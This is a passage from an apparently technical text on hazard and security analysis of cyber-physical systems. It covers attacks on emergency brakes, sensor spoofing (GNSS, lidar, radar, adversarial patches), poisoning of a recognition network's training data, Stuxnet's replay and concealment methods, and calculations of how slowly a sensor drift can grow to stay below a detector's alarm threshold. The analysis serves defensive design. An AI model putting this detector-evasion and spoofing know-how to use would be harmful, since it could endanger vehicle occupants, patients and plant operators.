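Another unsafe command tells the car to drive on the battery when the charge is critically low. The owner, wanting more performance, might cause this by injecting recorded battery messages through the diagnostic socket. A compromised telematics unit, the computer that handles the car's outside communications, might impersonate the upper controller, which is easy because messages on that network do not identify their sender. Several of the adversaries in this study have a legitimate reason to handle the car, so a defence that only keeps strangers out would not stop them.

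Schmittner and colleagues also found that the method generates a very large number of scenarios, which then need strict filtering, and that it requires other methods to rate the risks. The control loop leaves out connections that play no part in control, such as a link that collects battery data for an insurer, even though an intruder could misuse them. The researchers judged the method suitable for the concept phase of a design, preferably together with an analysis of the network, and left open whether it can handle much larger systems.

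### From the brake controller to the hydraulic unit

In the emergency brake, the command travels over the vehicle network to the hydraulic unit. An adversary can interfere with it there in five ways, which require different access and leave different signs:

| Interference | Access needed | What the controller's feedback shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting a "brake" command | A device that can send on the network | The car slows although neither the controller nor the driver is braking | The hydraulic unit reports a command that the controller has no record of sending |
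| Altering the requested force | Control of a device that relays the message, or of the computer at either end | The car slows less than expected | The unit reports a different figure from the one sent |
| Delaying the command | Control of a relaying device, or enough traffic to congest the network | The speed stays constant for longer than the usual 0.2 s | The message carries its sending time and arrives late |
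| Blocking the command | As for delay, or physical access to the line | The speed does not fall | The unit does not acknowledge the command |
| Replaying an old "brake" command | A device that can record and send on the network | The car slows as it does after an injected command | The message repeats an old serial number |

Altering a message on a shared line is usually harder than injecting one, because the receiver gets the original directly. An adversary who cannot change the original may still be able to follow it immediately with a contradictory message. An adversary can also replay a message without understanding it. A "brake" command recorded during a real emergency is correct except for its timing. Replayed on a clear road with a car close behind, it causes the rear-end collision from the earlier example.

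The signs in the last column depend on accurate reports. An intruder on the same network may be able to forge the hydraulic unit's acknowledgement, in which case the controller has to rely on the wheel speeds. Delaying a command also helps an attacker because the command remains genuine, so message authentication, which lets a receiver reject forgeries, does not prevent the delay.

Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, suggest a way to keep such an analysis manageable. Their hazard analysis separates the immediate effect of an error on a component from its cause, whether accidental or malicious. Errors can affect the hydraulic unit in only a few ways: it receives no command, a late one, a wrong one, or one that the controller never sent. An analyst can work out what each one does to the car before considering who or what might cause it.

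### How much delay and weakening the brake tolerates

In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s, the controller commands braking 34 m from the obstacle, and the car stops 5 m short. Since the car covers those 5 m in 0.25 s, any longer delay ends in a collision. With a delay of 0.5 s, the car travels 10 m further before it starts to slow. Together with the 4 m it covers while the pressure builds up, this leaves 20 m for braking at 8 m/s², and the impact speed is

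√(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) = √80 ≈ 8.9 m/s

For a delay of *d* seconds, between 0.25 and 1.5, the same calculation gives an impact speed of √(320 × (*d* − 0.25)) m/s:

| Delay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | The car stops 1 m short |
| 0.25 s | The car stops at the obstacle |
| 0.3 s | Impact at 4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | Impact at 8.9 m/s |
| 1 s | Impact at 15.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s or more | Impact at 20 m/s |

The impact speed rises steeply once the delay exceeds the limit, and a delay only 0.05 s too long causes a collision at walking pace or faster. With a delay of 1.5 s, the car reaches the obstacle before the brakes take effect, so delaying the command has the same result as blocking it.

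The wheel speeds reveal the delay too late for the controller to do much about it during this stop. The hydraulic unit always takes 0.2 s to build up pressure, so a constant speed during that period is normal. If the controller detects at 0.2 s that the car is not slowing, it has only 0.05 s left to send the command by another route, which has the same lag.

An adversary can also weaken the braking command without delaying it. The car hits the obstacle if it slows at less than the 6.7 m/s² calculated earlier. At 6 m/s², three quarters of the normal braking, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, and at half the normal braking it hits at 12.6 m/s. The driver would feel the car slow down in both cases.

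Leveson and Thomas advise against listing causes one at a time, because a list can hide their combined effects. The car still stops 2 m short of the obstacle with a delay of 0.15 s, and 1.4 m short with braking weakened to 7 m/s². With both, it hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s, a danger that an analyst would miss by testing each separately.

### At the actuator and beyond it

The hydraulic unit has its own computer, which an adversary might reach through a software update or a workshop tool. Altered software could limit the pressure, apply it late, ignore the command or brake without one. Replaying an old command also becomes simpler, because the adversary doesn't have to resend it over the network. The unit could still acknowledge every command correctly, so an acknowledgement shows only that the unit received the command, not that the brakes are on. A pressure sensor near the wheel would be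 better evidence, provided it does not report through the same computer.

Further along the path from controller to machine, an adversary needs physical access to the car or the road. Leveson and Thomas describe landings in which the brakes lack hydraulic pressure, or work properly while the wheels slide on a wet runway. An attacker could create similar conditions by draining a car's brake fluid or spilling oil on the road. Network logs would show nothing unusual, and the controller could detect the problem only from the car's motion.

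How the controller follows up its commands also affects how hard they are to block. Leveson and Thomas mention a common flaw in which the controller assumes that an earlier command succeeded. If the car's controller sends "start braking" once and assumes the car is braking, an adversary has to block only one message. If it repeats the command until the speed falls, the adversary has to keep blocking it, which requires sustained access and gives others more time to notice.

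### Commands from remote operators and fleet servers

A command can be false long before it reaches the vehicle's controllers. In the drone missions Carter and colleagues examined, mission planners define the flight plan, and an operator may order a turn of 30 degrees. The turn is correct at first, but if it lasts too long, the aircraft can stall. An adversary could therefore cause a crash by delaying the order that ends the turn, without forging anything.

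If an attacker delays a remote operator's order to stop a driverless taxi, the taxi's planner and brake controller keep working correctly from an outdated instruction. An injected order to proceed is also dangerous if the taxi gives the operator's commands priority over its own sensor readings. An attack through a compromised fleet server needs less precise timing and can reach hundreds of cars at once. Each taxi may be unable to recognise a false order from the server, which routinely sends changes of route or speed limit. The operator might notice the false orders, but only if someone compares the orders the cars report with those the control room gave.

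Torkildson and colleagues analysed such a case for the Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. Its commands set the vessel's position, speed and course, and control access to its systems. Using the guide words, the analysts found that a speed command from shore would arrive too late if somebody jammed the Wi-Fi connection. An adversary would only need to be within radio range. Because jamming can interrupt both directions, the shore controller might also stop receiving position reports, and their absence would be a warning. This finding came from analysis alone, and the analysts also concluded that they had missed some essential threats when using the guide words.

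In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles because attackers could take control of them remotely, as Torkildson and colleagues note. The press report they rely on describes hackers stopping a Jeep's engine on a highway. A control structure that contained only the driver and the engine computer would have no arrow to represent such a command.

### Conflicting commands

When two controllers can command the same actuator, the actuator needs a rule for choosing between them. Leveson and Thomas list a badly chosen priority rule among the reasons why a correct command may have no effect. Suppose the car's hydraulic unit follows the latest command. The controller has braked fully for one second, and the car is moving at 12 m/s with 14 m left, when an impostor sends "release". The car needs 9 m to stop from that speed, so it has 5 m to spare, which it covers in about 0.4 s. The hydraulic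 unit needs about 0.2 s of that to rebuild the pressure, so a release lasting longer than about 0.2 s causes a collision even if full braking resumes afterwards.

The engineers could instead have the unit carry out whichever command specifies the most braking. A false "release" command would then fail, but nobody could cancel a false "brake" command, which is the dangerous one when the road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind. Neither rule protects against both attacks, so the analyst has to repeat this part of the search whenever the engineers change the rule.

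A conflict can also begin well before the loss. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an adversary injects a command that switches an aircraft's wheel brakes to an alternate mode, which bypasses the brake unit. On landing, the brake unit sends the right command and nothing blocks it, but the brakes no longer respond. An analyst who looked only for interference at the moment of braking would find none. Feedback to the brake unit about the mode would reveal the switch beforehand.

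Altawairqi and Maarek apply similar reasoning to an attack on a German steel mill that the Federal Office for Information Security made public in 2014. The attackers entered the office network through a phishing email, moved to the production network, took over the plant's control system and disabled the blast furnace's safety settings. Components failed, staff could not shut the furnace down, and it was seriously damaged.

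In Altawairqi and Maarek's simplified model, a computer opens and closes a hot-air valve and starts and stops the cooling-water pumps. The plant needs all of these commands, but the furnace overheats if hot air flows while the pumps are off. An adversary could therefore cause damage by blocking or delaying the command that should start the pumps before the valve opens, or the one that should close the valve before the pumps stop. The authority did not name the mill, and the model is a reconstruction, so it shows how such an attack could work but not which commands the attackers used.

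### Injected faults in a surgical robot

Experiments on a surgical robot show how corrupted commands can affect a real machine. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied the RAVEN II, an open-source research robot. A surgeon moves the controls at a console, which sends the desired positions over a network. The robot's software translates these positions into motor commands, and a separate safety processor operates the brakes. The analysis covered the four types of unsafe control action, as well as commands that the controller gives but the machine does not follow.

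The software checks each motor command for excessive current. If it finds any, it stops sending a regular "watchdog" signal to the safety processor, which then halts the robot. Because the software makes this check before sending the command, it can catch a false instruction from the console that would drive a motor too hard, but not a command that somebody changes between the software and the motors.

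In 2,146 runs, Alemzadeh and colleagues simulated 45 hazard scenarios by inserting faults at 25 places in the control software while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most of the faults either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could fully record the effect, so the runs do not yield a reliable rate of dangerous outcomes. The researchers also had full access to the software when they inserted the faults. An attacker on the network might be unable to produce some of these faults, and could time others to do more harm.

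The robot's control program has one millisecond for each round of calculations and communication with the hardware. When the researchers inserted faults with a tool that briefly paused the program, the pause alone made the instruments vibrate and move unintentionally. To avoid this, they had to build the faults into this part of the software beforehand. The emergency brake tolerates a delay of a quarter of a second, so an analyst cannot apply one machine's delay limit to another.

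Halting the robot during an operation is also a hazard. In an earlier study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, Alemzadeh and colleagues found 536 system errors during procedures. In 488 of these, the surgical team had to restart the system, change to another kind of procedure or postpone the operation. The reports concern malfunctions, not attacks, but an adversary who can interrupt the watchdog signal could disrupt an operation in the same way without sending a false movement command.

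## Locating attacks on feedback and on the controller itself

A controller that nobody has tampered with can still issue a harmful command if its process model is wrong. The analyst therefore takes each unsafe control action and works backwards along the feedback path. In the emergency brake, that path begins with a radio wave bouncing off the obstacle. The radar turns the echo into a distance, which the vehicle network carries to the brake computer. Software there combines it with the camera's reading to produce a state estimate, a best guess at the true distance. The controller stores the estimate in its process model and brakes when it falls to 34 m. An error at any of these stages puts the wrong distance in the process model.

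### False signals and false messages

An adversary can falsify the message that a sensor sends or the physical signal that it measures. Falsifying the message requires access to the network or to the sensor's own computer. Message authentication stops an intruder on the network, but it does not protect against a false signal, because it verifies only who sent the measurement. For example, if a roadside transmitter makes a radar measure 44 m instead of 34 m, the radar sends "44 m" with a valid authentication code, and every entry in the network log is genuine.

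An attacker who falsifies the signal has to be near the car but needs no password, while one who breaks in through the network may be in another country and may reach many cars at once.

An analysis that starts from a list of components can easily miss false signals. Friedberg and colleagues' component layer contains devices and networks, but the echo travels through open air and belongs to neither. For every sensor, the analyst has to ask what it physically responds to and who else could produce that stimulus. For example, sound can disturb the inertial sensors that measure a drone's movements, and projected light can make a low-flying drone's downward-facing camera register movement that isn't there.

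### How wrong the range can be

In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s, covers 4 m before the brakes take effect, and then needs 25 m to stop. If the radar over-reports the gap by *b* metres, the controller commands braking when the true gap is 34 − *b*. This leaves 30 − *b* metres for slowing down, so the car hits the obstacle if *b* is more than 5. Its impact speed is

√(20² − 2 × 8 × (30 − *b*)) = 4 × √(*b* − 5) m/s

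for errors between 5 m and 30 m:

| Gap over-reported by | True gap at the command to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 31 m | The car stops 2 m short |
| 5 m | 29 m | The car stops at the obstacle |
| 6 m | 28 m | Impact at 4 m/s |
| 10 m | 24 m | Impact at 8.9 m/s |
| 20 m | 14 m | Impact at 15.5 m/s |
| 30 m | 4 m | Impact at 20 m/s |

An error of 10 m has the same effect as delaying the command by 0.5 s, because the car covers 10 m in that time. Late feedback causes this kind of error too. If a correct reading of the gap arrives 0.5 s late and the controller treats it as current, the stored gap is 10 m too long. Delays to the reading and the command add up, so the car stops in time if only one of them is 0.15 s late but hits the obstacle at 4 m/s if both are.

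A false speed can do similar damage. Suppose the controller calculates its braking distance from the wheel speeds and adds a reserve of 5 m. If the wheel sensors report 16 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the controller doesn't brake until the gap is about 24 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.8 m/s. Under-reporting the speed by about a tenth is enough to use up the reserve.

The direction of the error also matters. If the radar under-reports the distance to a real obstacle, the car just brakes early, but if the radar reports an obstacle on a clear road, the car brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle 15 m behind runs into it.

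### What a second sensor changes

Combining the readings of several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. Suppose the car's camera also measures the gap, correctly, while an adversary deceives only the radar. The outcome depends on how the software combines them:

| Rule | Radar over-reports the gap by 10 m | Radar reports an obstacle that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor can trigger braking | The car stops 5 m short | The car brakes, and the follower hits it |
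| Both sensors must agree | Impact at 8.9 m/s | The car drives on |

Averaging the two distances halves the error to 5 m, and the car stops right at the obstacle. If the software gives the radar four fifths of the weight, the error is 8 m and the car hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s. Which attack a second sensor protects against therefore depends on the rule for combining the readings, and the analyst has to know that rule before counting the sensor as a safeguard.

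*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. It represents each attack as a graph that runs from the interference through software errors to a physical consequence, and labels the arrows with the conditions under which an error propagates. A common condition is that the deceived sensor dominates the sensor fusion.

One of their examples is a ghost vehicle, which an attacker creates by firing laser pulses into a car's lidar. A ghost directly in front would make the car brake hard, but modern lidars and detection software make it difficult to create one closer than 5 m. A moving ghost at medium range is more feasible. The tracking software follows it from one measurement to the next, the prediction software extends its path into that of the car, and the planner brakes to avoid the collision predicted in the near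 future. An analyst who drew perception as a single box would miss this attack, since it depends on how tracking and prediction handle an error. The graphs are qualitative judgements. Two experts drew each one separately and then reconciled their versions, and 15 others gave feedback.

### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the timing of radio signals. Those signals are faint, so a nearby attacker can drown them out with stronger imitations. This attack, known as spoofing, makes the receiver calculate a false position.

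Driverless cars usually combine the satellite position with inertial sensor data and a lidar position, which the software gets by comparing the surroundings with a stored map. Engineers long regarded this combination as a defence against spoofing, until *Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) presented FusionRipper, an attack that defeats it under certain conditions.

The weakness lies in how the software weighs its sources. A Kalman filter, the usual method, predicts the car's next position from its last known movement and corrects the prediction with each new reading. The less certain the prediction, the larger the correction. As an illustration, suppose the typical error is 0.1 m for the prediction and 0.3 m for a satellite reading. The filter then gives the reading a weight of

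0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1

so a satellite position 1 m too far to the left moves the estimate by 10 cm. If the prediction becomes as uncertain as the reading, the weight rises to one half and the estimate moves by 50 cm.

The lidar should correct the estimate, but the software also discards readings that lie too far from its estimate, because they are probably faulty. Once the false signal has moved the estimate far enough, the software treats the correct lidar position as faulty and discards it. Researchers call this the take-over effect.

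Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, found that a car's motion makes the take-over more likely. Acceleration and turning change the equations with which the filter predicts the next position, and earlier work had treated their influence as negligible. In an initial experiment with turns, the effect occurred 16.7% of the time. The researchers then timed their spoofing to moments when the car was accelerating or cruising at high speed, and compared the results with FusionRipper:

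| Aim of the attack | Success, FusionRipper | Success, timed to motion | Average duration, FusionRipper | Average duration, timed to motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the road | 59.5% | 82% | 20.2 s | 16.6 s |
| Into the wrong lane | 45.5% | 73.5% | 24.5 s | 21.8 s |

The researchers evaluated the attack on driving data and on two fusion programs used in real vehicles, one of them from the Apollo driving system. They also tried it on actual vehicles. The rates count deviations from the lane rather than crashes, and a car that detects the kerb or an oncoming vehicle might still stop. The researchers also assume a capable attacker, who can keep the false signal's quality looking normal and track the car's speed and heading throughout. This attacker can create a suitable moment by braking sharply in front of the victim, which forces it to slow down and accelerate again.

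Adding sources does not help if the software resolves their disagreements badly. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) describes an attack on a smartphone that combines satellite, Wi-Fi, cellular and Bluetooth data. The position from the networks contradicted the false satellite position, but the phone still gave applications a position near the false one, because the spoofed signals appeared to give a very precise fix.

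According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a false GNSS track that matches the vehicle's real motion and the road network can evade filters that compare positions. The paper proposes comparing manoeuvres instead, so that if the track turns left at a junction, the car's cameras should also show a left turn. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, by Shen, Luo and colleagues, uses the camera's view of the lane markings to detect and correct sideways drift. Either check adds a feedback path for the analyst to examine, because an attacker could deceive the camera too.

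### False returns in lidar and radar

A lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, and an attacker with a stronger laser can overwrite those reflections to add or remove points in the lidar's picture of its surroundings. Earlier work removed almost all points across 80 degrees of the horizontal view. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used such lasers to attack the software that works out a car's position by matching lidar points to a map. An analysis of where this matching is vulnerable guided the attack, which caused position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than the width of a typical lane.

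This matters for satellite spoofing because the lidar position should expose a false satellite position. An analyst who treats the two positions as independent checks has to consider an attacker who interferes with both. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues list several limits on lidar attacks. The attacker has to hit the sensor from a suitable angle and distance, fog and heavy rain weaken the effect, and newer lidars check the timing of pulses or encode them. An error in the lidar position also reaches the planner only if the fusion software gives the lidar more weight than the other sources.

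Radar attacks can also create objects, hide them or shift their apparent distance. Shifting the distance requires a continuous sequence of false signals, so a single pulse could not produce the 10 m error in the braking example. Hiding an object requires enough power to swamp the radar, and the signal weakens with distance.

Shimizu and colleagues simulated this kind of jamming against an emergency brake. A car drove at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind parked vehicles, while a jammer ahead of the car drowned out the radar. The radar detected the pedestrian only when the distance was close to zero, and the car hit them. When the software combined the detections of the radar and the camera, the car stopped safely under the same jamming. The study tested this in only one simulated scenario, with an undisturbed camera. Combining detections this way is in effect the "either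 sensor" rule, which leaves the car open to false obstacles.

They also varied how many detections the software needed before it accepted an object as real. The car crashed less often when the software required two detections out of two than when it required nine out of twelve, although with the looser rule it sometimes braked too soon. The stricter rule is meant to filter out false obstacles, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to hide a real one because it delays detection. At ten measurements a second, nine detections take at least 0.8 s, in which the car in the braking example travels 16 m.

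### Deceptive images

Attackers can mislead a recognition network with adversarial patches, printed or projected patterns that they compute for this purpose. A patch on a vehicle may cause the network to miss the vehicle, and a patch on a traffic sign may cause it to mistake the sign for another. The camera records the pattern accurately and sends an authentic image, so the error first appears in the recognition software.

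Patches are harder to use on the road than in a laboratory. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that the pattern, computed beforehand, stays fixed while distance, angle and light change as the car approaches. Attackers can allow for this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views, and researchers have shown that the attack is difficult but still possible against moving vehicles. To hide an obstacle from the emergency brake, the patch would also have to keep working until the true gap fell below 29 m, because the car could still stop if the network recognised the obstacle again before then.

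Fusion clearly affects whether these attacks succeed. In the survey, patches that create or hide an object lead to accidents in cars that detect objects by camera alone. A misread sign leads to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data to check it against. Attackers have responded with objects that both camera and lidar miss. Success rates from tests of the recognition network alone are therefore weak evidence of whether the car will brake correctly, and an analyst should ask for tests that include the whole path to the command.

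### Changing the controller itself

Correct feedback doesn't protect a system if an adversary has changed how the controller uses it. In the emergency brake, changing the stored braking distance from 34 m to 24 m causes the same 8.9 m/s impact as a 10 m range error, even though every sensor reading is right. An altered algorithm can be more selective, and might brake normally in every test but ignore obstacles above a certain speed. The analyst therefore has to ask who can change the algorithm, as well as who can change a component's settings.

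The same question applies to maps, because many driverless cars use them to find their exact position. An attacker who displaces a lane on the map shifts the car's estimate of its position without interfering with a sensor. If the map also repeats the false speed limit that a patch causes the camera to read, the car has no conflicting data to expose the error. Unlike a roadside transmitter, which affects only passing cars, a false map affects every car that downloads it until the error is corrected.

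An attacker can interfere with a learned component before the car is built. By adding mislabelled pictures to the training data, the attacker might teach the recognition network to ignore pedestrians who carry a certain pattern. The network could still pass its tests, because ordinary test pictures don't contain the pattern. The attacker creates this weakness deliberately, whereas an adversarial patch exploits one that training left by accident. In the control structure, the attack point is the arrow from the people who train the network to the box that represents it.

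The update server can deliver any of these changes to the whole fleet. A digital signature prevents outsiders from altering an update on its way to the car, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who got into the supplier's systems before the supplier signed the update.

### Stuxnet as a set of control loops

The Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and its code combined most of these methods. The plant separates uranium isotopes in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning rotors arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. Industrial controllers ran the cascades, and operators supervised them on screens in a control room. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructs two separate attacks on this equipment, which differ in what they did to the control loop:

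| | Overpressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the machines | Closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave | Ran the rotors too fast or, on another occasion, almost stopped them and sped them up again |
| The plant's own control program | Kept running on recorded readings, but its commands had no effect | Did not run during the attack |
| What the operators' screens showed | A 21-second recording of normal readings, repeated | Normal speeds from before the attack |

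The overpressure attack came first. Its code sat between the controller's program and the controller's electrical inputs and outputs, and passed signals through unchanged until the process reached certain conditions. It then recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and played them back in a loop to the original program and the control room while operating the valves itself. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, it closed the valves of 110 centrifuges in a cascade and left those of the other 54 open. The attack ended after a fixed time or under certain conditions, one of which was that the pressure near the feed point reached five times its normal value.

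The attackers had to deal with one more control loop. Each stage of a cascade had an exhaust valve, which a small separate controller opened when the pressure rose too high. Langner thinks, with some reservations, that the attack code changed the pressure sensors' calibration so that these controllers treated every reading as normal and never opened the valves.

The speed attack, which followed in 2009, was simpler. The actuators were frequency converters, which set a motor's speed through the frequency of its power supply. According to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* by the security company Symantec, the code waited until it had observed about 13 days of normal operation. It then halted the original program and raised the converters' maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 Hz and then raised it to 1,064 Hz, over 50 minutes. The two sequences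 then alternated.

At 1,410 Hz, a rotor would turn at 84,600 revolutions a minute instead of the normal 63,000. The load from rotation grows with the square of the speed, so it would rise by about 80%. The rotor wall would move at 443 m/s, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* puts at the limit of what it could withstand, although the rotors may never have reached that speed. The slow sequence was dangerous because a rotor vibrates, and may break, each time it passes through certain critical speeds while slowing down or speeding up. A mechanical speed limiter would therefore have stopped only the fast sequence.

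The worm also hid the infection from the engineers who maintained the controllers. It replaced the software library that their programming computers used to communicate with the controllers. The false version intercepted calls to 16 of the library's 109 functions, including those for reading and writing code, and passed the rest on unchanged. An engineer who read back an infected program block received a clean copy, and an engineer who wrote a new version installed an infected one. In terms of the control structure, Stuxnet corrupted both the engineer's command (to install a program) and the feedback (the program read back from the controller).

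### Which controller was deceived

Young and Leveson (2014) describe Stuxnet differently. In their account, the automated controller registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, and commanded them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed. This would be a clear example of an intact controller with a false process model.

The technical record doesn't support this for the speed attack. The plant's own program was not running, so it was not interpreting speed readings or issuing commands. The attack code sent the commands, and half of its plan was to slow the rotors down. The false speeds misled people. In the terms of the analysis, the speed attack combined injected commands with false feedback to a human controller one level up.

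If Langner is right about the calibration, the overpressure attack does fit the pattern Young and Leveson had in mind. The small pressure controllers followed their own logic correctly but used a false pressure value, so they did not give the command to open the exhaust valves. This was an unsafe control action of the "not given" type, in a different loop from the one Young and Leveson named.

The distinction affects the choice of defence. More trustworthy speed sensors could have alerted the operators, but the halted program would still have lost control of the motors. A second, separately calibrated sensor might have been enough to make the pressure controllers open the valves.

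Symantec and Langner also disagree about why the operators' screens showed normal speeds. Symantec's analysts report that the false library played back recorded frequencies. Langner maintains that only the overpressure attack used playback, and that the speeds on the screens stopped changing because the halted program no longer updated them in the controller's memory. The operators would have seen much the same thing either way, since rotor speeds hardly vary in normal operation. But a time stamp from the controller's program on each reading would have exposed values that had stopped updating, whereas a library that plays back old readings could forge the time stamps too.

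The extent of the worm's damage remains uncertain. Langner notes that outsiders do not know how many controllers it infected, and that the centrifuge problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. He argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out over time and confuse the engineers, not to destroy the plant at once.

Nourian and Madnick (2014), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, analysed Stuxnet with CAST, the version of Leveson's approach for investigating past accidents. They identified five threats: false results sent to controllers, commands that replaced the operators' own, concealment of those commands, operators' inability to see the real process, and delayed reports. Their account of the commands is closer to the technical record than Young and Leveson's because it attributes them to Stuxnet rather than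 to mistaken decisions by the plant's controller. They conclude that the design had no independent check of whether the reported results were true.

Nourian and Madnick argue in the published version that designers could have found these weaknesses in advance. This is hard to judge because they worked backwards from a known attack. The best evidence for their claim is that, by going through the control loop, they also found a threat that Stuxnet did not use, delayed reports.

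Natanz had one feedback path that the worm could not falsify, which was the noise in the centrifuge hall. Slowing 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and speeding them up again changes that noise, and Langner thinks experienced staff would have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets.

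## Estimating how much manipulation causes a loss and whether it is noticed

The control structure shows where an adversary can interfere, but the analyst also needs to know how much interference causes a loss. For the emergency brake, the limits are a delay of 0.25 s or a range error of 5 m. These limits don't show whether the car would detect the manipulation in time to respond. Control engineers use a mathematical model of the attacked loop to study both questions together.

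### The attacked loop in equations

The model divides time into equal steps, numbered k. Control engineers call the controlled process the plant and describe its condition at each step by a list of numbers, the state x. For the emergency brake, the state consists of the gap and the speed. The letter u stands for the commands and y for the sensor readings:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B (u(k) + a_u(k))

y(k) = C x(k) + a_y(k)

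A, B and C are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the commands change it, and C how the readings depend on it. The adversary adds a_u to the commands and a_y to the feedback, and both are zero when there is no attack. Fuller versions also include random noise. With steps of 0.1 s, the first equation means roughly that in each step the gap shrinks by a tenth of the speed and the speed falls by a tenth of the deceleration.

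Most of the interference in the last two sections fits this form. If a radar over-reports the gap by 10 m, a_y is 10 m, and if an adversary weakens the brake from 8 to 6 m/s², a_u is −2 m/s². Blocking a command amounts to subtracting all of it. In a replay, a_y is the difference between the old reading and the current one. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) treats missing data the same way, because many controllers keep using the last value they received. The equations don't cover an adversary who alters the controller itself, because that changes the rule that produces u.

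### Residuals, alarms and the safe set

A detector runs the same equations without the adversary's terms to predict each reading. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. Noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual reaches a threshold.

The safe set contains every state in which the system is not in a hazard. The car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s leaves this set and enters the hazard "too close ahead" if the gap falls below 29 m before the brakes take effect.

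Teixeira and colleagues count an attack as successful if it drives the state out of the safe set, and as stealthy if the detector's residual stays below its alarm threshold throughout. A different detector, or a passenger who can see outside, could therefore still notice a stealthy attack.

### A slow drift in the radar range

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and its brake computer checks the radar every 0.1 s. The gap should shrink by 2 m between readings. The computer subtracts 2 m from the last reading and raises an alarm if the result differs from the new reading by more than 0.5 m. This difference is called the residual. If an attacker suddenly adds 10 m to the reported gap, the residual is 10 m and the computer raises an alarm. If the attacker instead increases the error by 0.4 m per reading, the residual stays at 0.4 m and the computer raises no alarm. After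 13 readings the error is 5.2 m, enough for a collision.

A cumulative test (known as CUSUM) adds the residuals up. It first subtracts an allowance from each one, here 0.1 m, and it never lets the total fall below zero. With an alarm threshold of 1 m, it catches the drift at the fourth reading:

| Reading | Range error | Residual | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.3 m |
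| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 4 | 1.6 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m (alarm) |

With an error of 1.6 m, the car still stops 3.4 m short of the obstacle. But an attacker who knows about the allowance can slow the drift to 0.1 m per reading, which never adds to the total. Building up an error of 5 m then takes 5 s, and the car covers 100 m in that time. The attack therefore has to begin when the obstacle is at least 129 m away, compared with 54 m for the faster drift. An attacker who also knows the threshold can start with an error of 1 m unnoticed, which shortens the attack to 4 s and the distance to 109 m. The cumulative test therefore forces the attacker to start earlier, possibly before the radar has detected the obstacle, but it doesn't rule the attack out.

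Tighter limits would catch slower drifts but cause more false alarms. The allowance of 0.1 m per reading corresponds to an error of 1 m/s in the car's own speed measurement, so designers cannot reduce it much without better sensors. Noise matters more for the one-step check. If the radar's readings scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, two successive errors differ by more than 0.5 m about 15 times in an hour of driving. Noise also hinders the attacker, because a drift of 0.4 m per reading would then cross the threshold on about one reading in four.

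Both tests rely on the obstacle standing still. A cyclist riding away at 4 m/s makes the gap shrink by 1.6 m per reading, exactly as the attack does, and would set off the cumulative test. The two cases can be distinguished by measuring the closing speed separately, which many radars do directly from the change in the echo's frequency. For the cyclist, the measured closing speed is 16 m/s, which matches the shrinking gap. During the attack, the radar still measures 20 m/s, although the reported gap shrinks at only 16 m/s. The attacker would have to falsify both values consistently, and the attacks that Shimizu and colleagues collected include jamming methods for each.

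### What the adversary knows, reads and changes

Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks by how much the adversary already knows about the system, which signals the adversary can read, and which the adversary can change. An adversary who only eavesdrops does not alter any signals, but may be preparing a more complex attack.

| Attack | Knowledge required | Signals read | Signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
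| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None for the false data | Those to be replayed | The same ones |
| Bias injection | The lasting effect of a constant error on the state and the residual | None | Adds a constant to readings, commands or both |
| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the plant | None | Commands |

In a zero-dynamics attack, the adversary calculates false commands whose effects cancel out in every sensor reading while the state changes. The size of these commands is multiplied by the same factor at each step. The disturbance dies away if the factor is below 1, but with a factor of 1.1 it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The plant's physical design determines whether a growing attack is possible, so the analyst can check for it before anyone has chosen a detector.

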